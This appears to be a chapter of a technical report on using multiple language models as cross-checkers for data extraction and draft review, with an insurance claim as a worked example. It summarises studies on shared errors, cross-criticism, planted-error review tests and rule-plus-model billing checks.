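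Whether models all fail on the same question also depends on the form of the answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave a large pool of models the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. With options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, every model failed on 10 of the 79. When dozens of models choose from a short list, one of them is likely to pick the right answer by luck. Extracting data from documents is closer to the version without options, since a model is very unlikely to guess an invoice total. Random slips in free answers rarely match, so comparing models helps catch them, but a plausible misreading can still lead two models to the same wrong value.

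### Why pairs don't settle what a group will do

Chen also shows that the overlap between pairs doesn't determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose models A, B and C each get two of four yes-or-no files wrong:

| | File 1 | File 2 | File 3 | File 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case: wrong models | none | A, B | A, C | B, C |
| Second case: wrong models | A, B, C | A | B | C |

In both cases, each pair of models shares exactly one error. A majority vote gets three files wrong in the first case and one in the second. If the pipeline instead sends every disagreement to a reviewer, the second case is worse. Every error in the first case goes to the reviewer, but in the second, file 1 passes because all three models give the same wrong answer. A company that has measured only how often pairs of models share errors can't tell which case it is in. All 67 models in Chen's study failed on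 the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), compared with the 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how many independent votes a panel of nine models from seven families provides. The panel read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or left it open, much as a checker compares a draft with its source. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so by a standard formula for correlated samples the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member on 71.8%.

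All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors were independent, that would be expected on fewer than one item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. In about half of the errors that all nine made, the models reported a contradiction where there was none. The 9.1% rate shouldn't be applied to claims in AI-written documents, because the test deliberately included many items on which people disagree and the models are now old.

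### What a different model family buys

The formula for joint errors on yes-or-no questions separates accuracy from correlation. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, then

probability that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong 0.5% of the time. At worst, the second model is wrong only when the first is too, and both are wrong 5% of the time. That is ten times as often, with no change in either model's accuracy.

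They then compared pairs from 15 open models on five datasets, using simple classifiers trained on each model's internal activity instead of its written answers. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is partly because some models available only for mixed pairs were less accurate.

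Suppose two models each get 8% of 10,000 yes-or-no findings wrong. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both are wrong on 329 findings. That number falls to 255 if the correlation drops to 0.26, and to 239 if the correlation stays at 0.36 but both error rates drop to 6%. A checker whose errors are less correlated with the first model's is therefore worth having, but not if it is noticeably less accurate.

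Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The pipeline asks each model, separately, whether "the claimant was paid" is true and whether "the claimant was not paid" is true. If two models accept both statements, they share an error, because one of the statements must be false. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair jointly accepted was false, and this test could prove 2% to 11% false. The test misses shared errors when the models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

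### Shared inputs and shared habits

Models can also share an error because they share an input, such as a misread scan. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four models search 15,600 annual reports of US companies for debt covenants, which are conditions that a borrower must meet. All four read the same preselected text under the same rules. When Gun had other models read a sample of the reports in full, about one in twenty of those that all four had marked as negative contained a qualifying threshold. Including the exhibits attached to the reports raised every model's result and reduced the measured growth in such disclosures since the early 2000s by about two fifths.

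*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of scoring model. The possible causes it lists are literal reading, shared training, and conventions that the human raters never wrote down, but its data can't show which of these were responsible.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, drew 50 answers per question and found that models often repeat a wrong answer very consistently. Models from different providers also shared these consistent errors more often than would be expected by chance. As in the programming tests, switching models varied the results more than rerunning the same one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that review sessions shared 52% to 62% of their findings when they used the same model and 37% to 46% when they used different models.

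### Scanned pages

Visual errors matter here because so many claim files are scans. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

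The 73% isn't an error rate for scans, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. Of these questions, 58% include an image, and only 44 test reading text in an image. A language model also assigned the causes, though using a second model gave nearly the same share. The result is still relevant to forms, where the meaning of a mark often depends on its position. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tested GPT-5.4-mini on scanned psychological assessments, reports errors such as a circled 3 read as a 4 and a score taken from the wrong row.

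Different models often fail on the same image. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into sets of four close variants. In one set on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three caused few failures. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) similarly found that when five or more models failed one of its visual tasks, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason.

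More reasoning does little to reduce visual errors. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model solved all four variants of a question on every one of four tries. Increasing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high raised this rate by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. A checker that misreads a box on a scan will therefore probably still misread it with more reasoning.

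People have different weaknesses from the models. On the candidate questions, people did best on the visual ones (84% right) and worst on mathematics and symbol manipulation (76%). The models' ranking on the final questions was the reverse, with the visual ones last. So if Bregman's claim form has a box for unpaid work, a reviewer who looks at the scan for a few seconds may catch an error that several models share.

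## Two models extract data from clinical trial reports

A systematic review combines the results of all the studies on a medical question. Traditionally, two people read each study separately, fill in the same form, then compare forms and settle any differences. Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews*, gave this work to two language models. An insurer could process a claim file the same way. The paper's results are detailed enough to estimate how many errors the second model exposed.

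The two models, OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, date from 2024 and are now obsolete, but several teams used the same method with newer models in 2026.

### What disagreement exposed

Khan and colleagues used 22 publications on ten trials of treatments for advanced prostate cancer. Each model extracted 23 variables from each publication, covering the trial's design, patients and outcomes, without seeing the other model's answers. The researchers compared the answers, requiring numbers to match exactly and text to have the same meaning. They used a hand-compiled record as the correct answers.

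The researchers refined their prompts on five of the publications and tested them on the other 17, which gave 391 answers per model. The two models agreed on 342 of these (87%), and 94% of the agreed answers were right. On the other 49, GPT-4-turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude was right 50% of the time.

About 21 of the agreed answers were therefore wrong, and these are silent errors. Among the 49 disputed answers, about 29 of GPT-4-turbo's were wrong. If GPT-4-turbo is the first model and Claude the checker, disagreement exposed about 29 of some 50 errors, a catch rate of 58%, and sent one answer in eight to a person. A random sample of the same size would have contained about six errors. (The counts are approximate. GPT-4-turbo's reported overall accuracy of 89% implies 43 errors, not 50.)

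Most of the silent errors were probably omissions. When both models reported the same value, it was almost always right (precision rounds to 1.00), but recall on the agreed answers was only 0.92. The two models rarely invented the same value. About 2.5% of each model's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 0.25% of the agreed answers.

The pipeline may have caused some of the shared omissions. The same software prepared the text for both models, removed the appendices, and chose which pages to send as images by searching for the words "table" and "figure". GPT-4-turbo also merged both its own and Claude's partial answers from different sections of a publication. A value lost at any of these points would be missing from both records.

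Requiring an evidence span doesn't solve this problem, because a model that leaves a field blank has no text to quote. In Ana Bregman's file, both models might leave the "payment received" field blank, although she states on the claim form that she took no money. An insurer could flag blanks in important fields for review even when the models agree.

The results were much better on the five publications that the researchers had used to refine the prompts. The models agreed on 96% of answers, and 99% of the agreed answers were right. That left about one silent error in 115 answers, compared with about one in 19 in the test. A company that measures its pipeline on the files it used to write the prompts will probably underestimate its silent errors too.

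### Letting the models criticise each other

Khan and colleagues then gave each model the other's answer to the 49 disputed questions, together with the source text or image, and told it to verify that answer. The models now agreed on 25 of the 49, and 76% of these 25 answers were right.

| | Agreed and right | Agreed and wrong | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before cross-criticism | about 321 | about 21 | 49 |
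| After cross-criticism | about 340 | about 27 | 24 |

Cross-criticism halved the number of answers for a person to review, but it added about six silent errors. Answers the models agreed on only after cross-criticism were wrong 24% of the time, compared with 6% for those they agreed on at the first attempt. A pipeline should therefore record whether agreement came before or after cross-criticism, and an insurer that cares more about wrong payments than about review time should probably skip cross-criticism.

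Cross-criticism also seems to have discarded some right answers. Two different answers can't both be right, so before this step one of the models had the right answer in about 91% of the disputes (45 of 49). Afterwards, 19 of the newly agreed answers were right. In the 24 remaining disputes, GPT-4-turbo was right 18% of the time and Claude 45%, so one of them was right in about 15. In roughly ten cases, therefore, one model was right at first but neither was right at the end. Each model's own accuracy still rose, so a designer who looked only at accuracy would not notice the loss. The reviewer should see the original answers as well as the revised ones.

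A third model can also settle the disputes. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations of teaching, had two models assess 429 studies without seeing each other's answers. They disagreed on at least one field in 405 of them. A third model, GPT-5.6 Terra, saw both assessments and decided only the 1,545 disputed labels. In 347 cases it proposed a positive label without an exact supporting quote, and the pipeline changed the label to negative.

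That rule works well against unsupported statements, but it can also leave out a correct finding because its quotation is missing. The review does not claim that two models are equivalent to two independent human readers.

### The same method with newer models

*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on eight studies of repeat knee ligament surgery in young patients, with 48 fields per study. Both models were fully right on 315 of the 384 fields (82%), both were wrong on 15, and both were incomplete on 28. At least one was fully right on 339 (88%) when the figures in the study's table are added up, though the abstract gives 365.

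GPT-5.2 got 56 fields wrong or incomplete, and Gemini was fully right on only 11 of these. Both models were incomplete on 28 fields, and in nearly all of them they gave the same incomplete answer, so comparing them would not have flagged the problem. The grading was strict, since an average without its range counted as incomplete, and 11 of the 28 fields came from a single publication. But the pattern resembles the one in the older test, where omissions also made up much of what the comparison missed.

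Running both models cost $3.22 for all eight studies, or about 40 cents each. Khan and colleagues had earlier paid $3.40 per publication, plus $2.06 for cross-criticism.

### How much agreement to require

With more than two models, a designer can choose how many must agree before the pipeline accepts an answer without review. Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026), in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, compared several such rules. Four models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, extracted 22 variables from 91 articles on AI in brain imaging. The researchers had already sorted the variables into low, medium and high complexity. The table covers 1,994 answers. In the last column, an answer is right if it means the same as the reference, even in different words.

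| Accept without review if | Answers accepted | Wrong, exact wording | Wrong, by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four models agree | 910 (46%) | 14.2% | 4.7% |
| At least three agree | 1,240 (62%) | 23.0% | 10.7% |
| All four agree and the variable is simple | 524 (26%) | 3.4% | at most 3.4% |

Lowering the requirement from four models to three adds 330 accepted answers, 90 of which are wrong even when judged by meaning. Sanlier and colleagues therefore suggest that a person quickly check those 330 and fully review everything below that level. They estimate that this would reduce the reviewers' work by 59%, assuming that a quick check takes a fifth as long as a full review, but nobody timed the reviewers to test this.

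The kind of variable mattered as much as the number of models that agreed. When scored by exact wording, unanimous answers were right 96.6% of the time for simple variables, 73.2% for medium ones and 38.1% for complex ones. The last figure rests on only 21 answers, and is probably low partly because of differences in wording. It still supports sending some fields to a person regardless of the models' answers. For example, an insurer might accept Bregman's invoice amounts when all the models agree, but always have a person decide whether she was doing paid work.

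Wording also affects how many answers go to review. The study used a fairly literal comparison, which counted all four models' answers as different on 345 items. In 96.2% of these cases, at least one answer had the right meaning. A pipeline that treats "broken wrist" and "wrist fracture" as a disagreement wastes the reviewer's time. Making the models choose from a fixed list, as the claims prototype does for injury severity, avoids many of these false disagreements.

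### Errors that a model repeats every time

Running the same model several times is simpler than paying a second supplier, and differences between its answers reveal some errors. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one task, each model judged ten papers on laboratory-grown brain tissue against 23 yes-or-no reporting criteria. When all five runs of a model gave the same answer, it matched the human reviewers 93.2% of the time. The majority answer matched 65.0% of the time when the runs split four to one, and 55.2% when they split three to two.

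Disagreement between runs is therefore a good reason to involve a person. Even when all the runs agreed, they were wrong 6.8% of the time. That figure excludes the one-fifth of assessments on which the two human reviewers disagreed, which were presumably the hardest.

In another task, the models extracted measurements of calcium binding from 18 papers. Across all seven models, 76.4% of the values were right in all five runs, 19.2% were right in some runs and 4.4% were wrong in all five. A single run got about 11% of the values wrong on average. About two-fifths of those errors were on values that the model got wrong in every run, so rerunning it and voting can't correct them.

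*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied self-consistent errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or more. All four types of detection method in the study did poorly on self-consistent errors. Methods that look for variation between answers did no better than chance, because there was no variation to find.

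*Too Consistent to Detect* also found that self-consistent errors often differ from one model to another, so using a different model can help. Models still share some of these errors, more often than chance would produce. The study's remedy combines internal signals from both models, but commercial suppliers may not give access to those signals.

Romanov and colleagues also compared repeated runs of one model with single runs of several models. On the criteria where the human reviewers agreed, the majority answer from five runs of one model matched theirs 89.2% of the time. One run each from three different models reached 92.1% with two fewer runs, and one run each from five models reached 93.3%.

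### Scoring the checker's surprise

A checker can also disagree without writing an answer of its own. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, feed the question and the first model's answer to a second model and read off the probability it assigns to each token of that answer. The surprise score, called cross-model perplexity, is

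surprise = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability of each token in turn. Suppose Bregman's file says 9 March and the first model writes "19 March". If the checker gives "19" a probability of 2% and "March" 98%, the score is 1/√(0.02 × 0.98) = 7.1. For "9 March", with probabilities of 95% and 98%, it would be 1.04. A second score, cross-model entropy, measures how uncertain the checker is at each position, whatever the first model wrote there.

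Gorbett and Jana tested the scores on seven small open models. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows some of the model pairs, with the first model's uncertainty about its own answer for comparison. The last column gives the result of having the checker answer the question itself and comparing the two answers.

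| First model and checker | Task | First model's uncertainty | Checker's surprise | Checker's uncertainty | Comparing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, Qwen-7B | Multiple choice | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| OLMo-7B, Qwen-7B | Questions about a text | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | Questions about a text | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Mistral-7B, Qwen-7B | Questions about a text | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.77 | not reported |
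| Mistral-7B, Qwen-7B | School mathematics | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

The surprise score worked best on multiple-choice questions, where it beat the first model's own uncertainty in 12 of 15 pairs. Results varied widely between pairs on questions about a text, which are closer to document extraction. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B, right answers tended to get higher surprise scores than wrong ones. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to gaps in knowledge that both models share, and note that the score can also penalise a correct answer in unfamiliar wording.

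Comparing answers did better on average than the surprise score on all the tasks, by a little on multiple choice (0.76 against 0.75) and by a lot on mathematics (0.90 against 0.62), where the checker was often much more accurate than the first model. It takes more computation because the checker has to generate text. A claim file with a few dozen short fields needs little extra computation, so a second extraction is probably the better choice there. The scores make more sense for monitoring very large volumes, after they have been tested on the exact pair of models and type of document.

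### When the models agree and the human record differs

All these error counts depend on the human record being right. Romanov and colleagues used a published table of measurements as their human record, and found several mistakes in it because almost all the models disagreed with it in the same places. For example, the table used a wrong conversion factor and gave 25°C where the source had only "room temperature". They corrected the table before scoring the models. An insurer could similarly look for old mistakes by rereading closed claims on which several models agree with each other but not with the original decision.

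Such agreement is only a reason to reread the file. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.0 extract 21 fields from 536 papers on Covid-19 simulations. The two models agreed with each other 87.1% of the time on whether a paper's simulation built on an existing one, but matched the human record only 77.6% and 80.0% of the time. Cinar and colleagues suggest that high agreement combined with low accuracy may point to errors in the human data. The human readers had agreed with each other only 74% of the time on average before a third person settled their differences. But both models come from OpenAI and received the papers through the same OpenAI PDF reader, so they could also have made the same mistakes.

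## A test of 900 reviews on documents with planted errors

When two models fill in the same form, software can compare their answers field by field. A checker reviewing a finished draft has no fields to compare, so it has to find errors by reading. Researchers can measure how well it does this by planting errors in documents and counting how many of them it reports.

*When Does a Second Model Help?*, published in October 2026 by Song Tae-Eun, who works at a Korean company, used this method for 900 reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten short programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each text, 150 in total. One error made a program count Saturday as a business day, and another made a script credit OpenAI with a technical standard that came from Anthropic. Claude also produced the baseline reviews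 and wrote the analysis scripts. Song, the only author, oversaw all of this work. Results could differ for texts written by another model.

### What each reviewer saw

Song tested ten arrangements, which differed in the reviewing model and in what it was given besides the text. In one, Claude reviewed the texts in the session where it had written them, with the whole conversation available. In another, it reviewed them twice in that session. Two more used new Claude sessions, either with or without the original request. The other six used three outside models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the request but always without the conversation. Each arrangement covered all 30 texts three times.

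| Reviewer | Sees besides the text | Catch rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | Conversation, request | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Claude, same session, second pass | Conversation, request, first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude, new session | Request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Claude, new session | Nothing | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Request | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
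| GPT-5.4 | Nothing | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nothing | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Nothing | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, 32.3%, against 28.6% for Claude in a new session with only the text. With 30 texts, a gap this size could easily arise by chance, so the test can't establish whether GPT-5.4 is better or the two are equal. GPT-5.4 caught more errors (38% to 40%, against 27%) at slightly lower precision. An insurer more worried about missed errors than reading time would probably prefer it.

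Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 at best matched that of Claude reviewing its own work in the same session. Its flags were right more often than any other reviewer's, but it raised too few of them. It was also less reliable. Flash working without the request produced eight of the 14 outside reviews that crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output. Song excluded failed reviews from the table. Counting them as reviews that found nothing would lower Flash's F1 without the request from 27.0% to 24.6%.

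All the catch rates are low, partly because the reviewers had no source documents. They had to judge a tutorial from its text and their general knowledge, whereas a checker for Ana Bregman's claim can compare the draft with her file.

The scoring also lowers the figures. Software gave each flag up to three points for naming the right line, up to four for sharing keywords with the stored description of the error, and one for the right error type. Two points were enough for a catch, so a flag could qualify just by naming the right line. An accurate flag could count as a false alarm if it used unexpected words or identified a real error that Claude had made by accident. Nobody checked the matches by hand.

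An earlier study, *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), used the same 30 texts but a scoring program that handled Korean word endings better. The F1 of a Claude review in a new session was 37.6% instead of 28.6%. Song attributes the increase to the scoring, not to better reviews. It is more than twice the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude in the October test, which used the older scoring.

### A new session or a second pass

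The Claude reviews come from *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026). Its first version reported that reviewing in a new session clearly beat reviewing in the same one, but this was true only of the first of three runs, where the new session's F1 was 37.2%, compared with 25.0% and 23.7% in the others. Song later discovered that in one run of the same-session reviews, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, and nobody can now tell whether a model produced them. Without that run, the new session's lead shrinks from 4.1 points to 1.5 and is no longer significant. The other Claude runs have no raw records either, so they remain unverified.

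Small tests of this kind often produce unstable results. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) had a pipeline review eight pieces of code with planted defects, three times each. One set of 24 first-round reviews found 15 defects, and another set of 24 with identical instructions found 20. An apparent gain from a second pass was no longer statistically significant once Kwon stopped treating repeated reviews of the same code as independent.

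In Song's test, a second pass in the same session had an F1 of 21.7%, significantly worse than Claude in a new session with only the text. No other arrangement differed significantly from the new session. For the second pass, Song told Claude that it might have missed something and should focus on parts it had not mentioned before. That wording makes weak objections more likely, and Claude may also have left errors out of the second list because it had already reported them.

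A second round in a new session also lowered F1. In one arrangement in *More Rounds, More Noise*, Claude reviewed each text and wrote questions about it, another session answered them, and a new session reviewed the text again. This raised the catch rate from 53% to 61%, but false alarms rose from 5.2 to 8.5 per text and F1 fell from 37.6% to 30.3%. The second round found about one new planted error for every nine new false alarms. Song concludes that one round is best, but if missing an error means wrongly paying Bregman's €610 and a false alarm takes a minute to dismiss, catching one more error is worth dismissing nine false alarms.

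The trial runs for that study also showed that letting the models correspond led them to criticise the answers instead of the text in some of the new flags. A checker should probably get the draft and the file but not the discussion about them.

A model that checks its own answer in a new session no longer has the earlier conversation, but it still has the same weaknesses. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then judge answers in a new session, with no indication of which model had written them. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was their own as when it was another model's, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how plausible each model's errors were. When a model answered a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer,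 it gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time.

Narrower questions worked better. Jin and colleagues had the model identify which visible detail would separate the proposed answer from an alternative, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers the model had accepted and overturned 12% of the correct ones. For Bregman's claim, the question would be "Is there a 1 in front of the 9?" rather than "Is 19 March correct?"

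### One review of each kind

The strongest result in Song's October test is that a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found significantly more of the planted errors than two Claude reviews did. One Claude review in a new session found 56 of the 150 errors, and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. Because 35 errors appeared in both reviews, the pair found 85 in total, or 57%. Two Claude reviews in new sessions together found 64, or 43%.

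Both totals come from the best pairs of runs. Other pairs of Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews found as few as 67 errors, and other pairs of Claude reviews as few as 45. Even the worst mixed pair found slightly more than the best Claude pair. However, the pairs reuse the same few runs, so they aren't independent confirmations.

The two models still missed many of the same errors. If they had caught errors independently, they would have had about 56 × 64/150 = 24 catches in common and together missed 54 of the 150 errors. They actually missed 65. The correlation between their misses is about 0.31, between the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models from the same family (0.36) and from different families (0.26). Some of the 65 may result from the scoring, because both models will appear to have missed an error if its stored description shares few words with any sensible flag.

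The mixed pair, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review, may have found more errors than two Claude reviews simply because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer. A single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as the two Claude reviews together. A fairer comparison is with two GPT-5.4 reviews, which are available for 29 of the texts. In those texts, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference of 4 percentage points is not significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 10. Much of the gain over two Claude reviews therefore seems to come from using GPT-5.4, and mixing the models may add a little more.

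Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total from 85 to 87. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit from adding models in a separate test on research papers with planted errors. GPT-5.5 alone caught 71.6% of the errors, and six models together caught 83.3%. Five more reviews by one model would probably have caught some of the additional errors too.

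How the software organised the review made a similar difference. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors when it read each paper in a single prompt, and 71.6% when the software showed it one passage at a time, with the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the paper. Changing how the checker reads a document may help as much as adding more checkers.

More reviews also mean more false alarms. In Song's test, a Claude review in a new session raised an average of about three per text, and an outside review raised nearly four. A person who reads both reviews has to dismiss up to seven flags per text, though some may be duplicates, to find fewer than three planted errors. Reading only the flags that the reviewing model marked as major or critical would raise the share of correct flags from 28% to 33% for the outside models and from 25% to 40% for Claude.

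Song also repeated the comparison on published results from an older test, in which Claude 3 Opus was the outside checker. The mixed pair caught 0.5 percentage points more errors than two same-model reviews, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. Those models date from early 2024, and the task was to judge whole answers as right or wrong, so this result doesn't refute the October one.

### Types of error and kinds of text

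Each text contained five planted errors, each of a different type. The table gives the catch rates, with an equivalent error from a draft on Bregman's claim. The outside models saw the request, but Claude did not.

| Planted error | Equivalent in Bregman's draft | Claude, new session | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | X-ray listed at €120 instead of €210 | 48% | 35% | 48% | 58% |
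| Contradiction | €610 in the summary, €760 in the payment line | 37% | 33% | 38% | 53% |
| Unsuited to its setting | Payment by a method the insurer doesn't offer | 13% | 9% | 9% | 26% |
| Open to misreading | "Claim closed" when only the payment is complete | 19% | 7% | 16% | 34% |
| Omission | No mention of the exclusion for paid work | 19% | 17% | 14% | 21% |

Wrong facts were the easiest to catch. Omissions were hard for every model, although each was asked whether anything important was missing. *Critical or Compliant?* reported much higher catch rates for omissions, but those were missing steps in a chain of reasoning, where the next step often reveals the gap. The rest of a tutorial doesn't reveal a missing paragraph in the same way. An insurer can avoid the problem by giving the checker a list of points that every draft must cover.

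The results also seem to depend on the kind of text. On programs, Claude in a new session had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 with the request (40.7% against 37.2%). On tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored much higher (42.1% against 24.5%), and all six arrangements with outside models beat all four with Claude. Song suggests that the model that wrote a program understands its structure better, while another model reads prose with different expectations.

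There are two reasons for doubt. Even on programs, GPT-5.4 caught slightly more errors than Claude (40% against 37%), and Claude's higher F1 came from fewer false alarms. The scoring may also explain part of the gap on tutorials. In the first run, 20 of Claude's 30 new-session reviews were in English, but the scoring program looked for Korean keywords. This probably affected reviews of programs less, because they can name an exact line. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Claude reviewed the same tutorials in Korean and had an F1 of 44.6% under the improved scoring, slightly above GPT-5.4's F1 under the old scoring. The improved scoring would presumably raise GPT-5.4's F1 too, so the real gap is unknown.

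### False alarms from missing knowledge

A checker from another company can also raise false alarms because it lacks information that the first model has. Song sorted the outside models' 1,995 false alarms by keyword and attributed 187 (9.4%) to this cause. In 136 of the 187, the checker said that a feature or tool didn't exist, usually one related to Claude. Nobody verified the sorting, so the share is approximate.

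In a claims pipeline, a checker might flag a drug approved after its training ended, or a treatment code that the clinic's association introduced this year. The flag would look like a valid report of an unsupported statement. If the pipeline sends flagged drafts back to the first model for correction, that model may remove a correct entry. Ordinary software can check whether the drug or code exists by looking it up in a current register, without using either model.

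### A checker from another provider that made no difference

Larger studies on problems with one right answer more clearly favour checking with a different model. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured how much more often the answers a checker accepted were right than answers overall. In the earlier example of 10,000 files, 92% of all drafts were right, compared with 97.3% of those the checker passed, so the gain would be 5.3 percentage points.

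The gain was larger when the checker came from another model family, and it shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own work. Lu and colleagues suggest this is partly because these models already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from the Qwen3 family.

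*RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage from using another model as the checker on a different task. GPT-4.1 wrote programs that had to call several software tools correctly, for example to plan a trip. Before each program ran, a checker turned the task and the tools' documentation into a checklist, marked each item as passed or failed, and returned the program for repair, for at most five rounds. The final programs gave the right result 85.2% of the time when GPT-4.1 was its own checker and 86.1% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the checker.

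The test has only 48 tasks, so the difference is less than half a task. The Claude checker ran only three times, with 43, 41 and 40 tasks solved, while the GPT-4.1 checker ran ten times. LeVine and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't need a second provider, but leave open whether other pairs of models would do better. This is somewhat reassuring for pipelines that use the same model to produce and criticize the work, as one underwriting system does.

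The checklist mattered much more than the choice of checker. GPT-4.1 solved 65% of the tasks without any check and 60% when it criticised its own work without a checklist. It solved 80% with a general checklist and 85% with one written for each task. A detailed checklist leaves less to the checker's judgment, which may be why using a different model as the checker helped so little.

But a checklist can introduce errors if the document it is based on is wrong. When LeVine and colleagues put wrong parameter names in the tools' documentation, GPT-4o's success rate with the checklist fell from 83% to 42%. Without any check it was 60%, because the model often worked out the right call despite the documentation. The checker then made it change those correct calls to match the wrong names. The same could happen to Bregman if the insurer's policy summary listed her deductible as €250 instead of €150.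 A first model that had read the policy itself would propose €610, and a checker working from the summary would make it change that to €510.

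## Coded rules combined with a model: medical bills and bank loan files

Software can subtract Ana Bregman's deductible, but it can't check whether the doctor's note supports each line of the clinic's invoice, because that requires reading the note. Two prototypes from autumn 2026 divide the work very differently. A German billing checker uses software for codes, dates and quantities, and a model only for the text. An Austrian bank's loan checker uses a model for nearly everything, including extracting the rules.

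### How the billing checker works

Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026) describe the German system in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*. It receives a treatment date, the doctor's notes and a list of billed items, each with a code and a quantity. It also has a fee catalogue in dated versions. For each code, the catalogue gives a description, the maximum quantity, the codes that may not appear on the same bill, and the details the notes must contain.

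1. Software picks the catalogue version that was valid on the treatment date. If there is none, or more than one, the system abstains.
2. Software looks up every code, adds up the quantities billed under it, compares the total with the limit, and searches for codes that exclude each other.
3. The model answers one question per item: do the notes support this item? It sees the notes, the quantity, the description and the required details, but not the limits or exclusions. It answers "supported", "contradicted" or "information missing". For the first two answers it must copy an evidence span from the notes.
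4. Software searches the notes for each quotation. If a "supported" or "contradicted" verdict has no quotation that appears there word for word, software replaces the verdict with "incomplete". It does the same if the model times out or returns an unusable answer.
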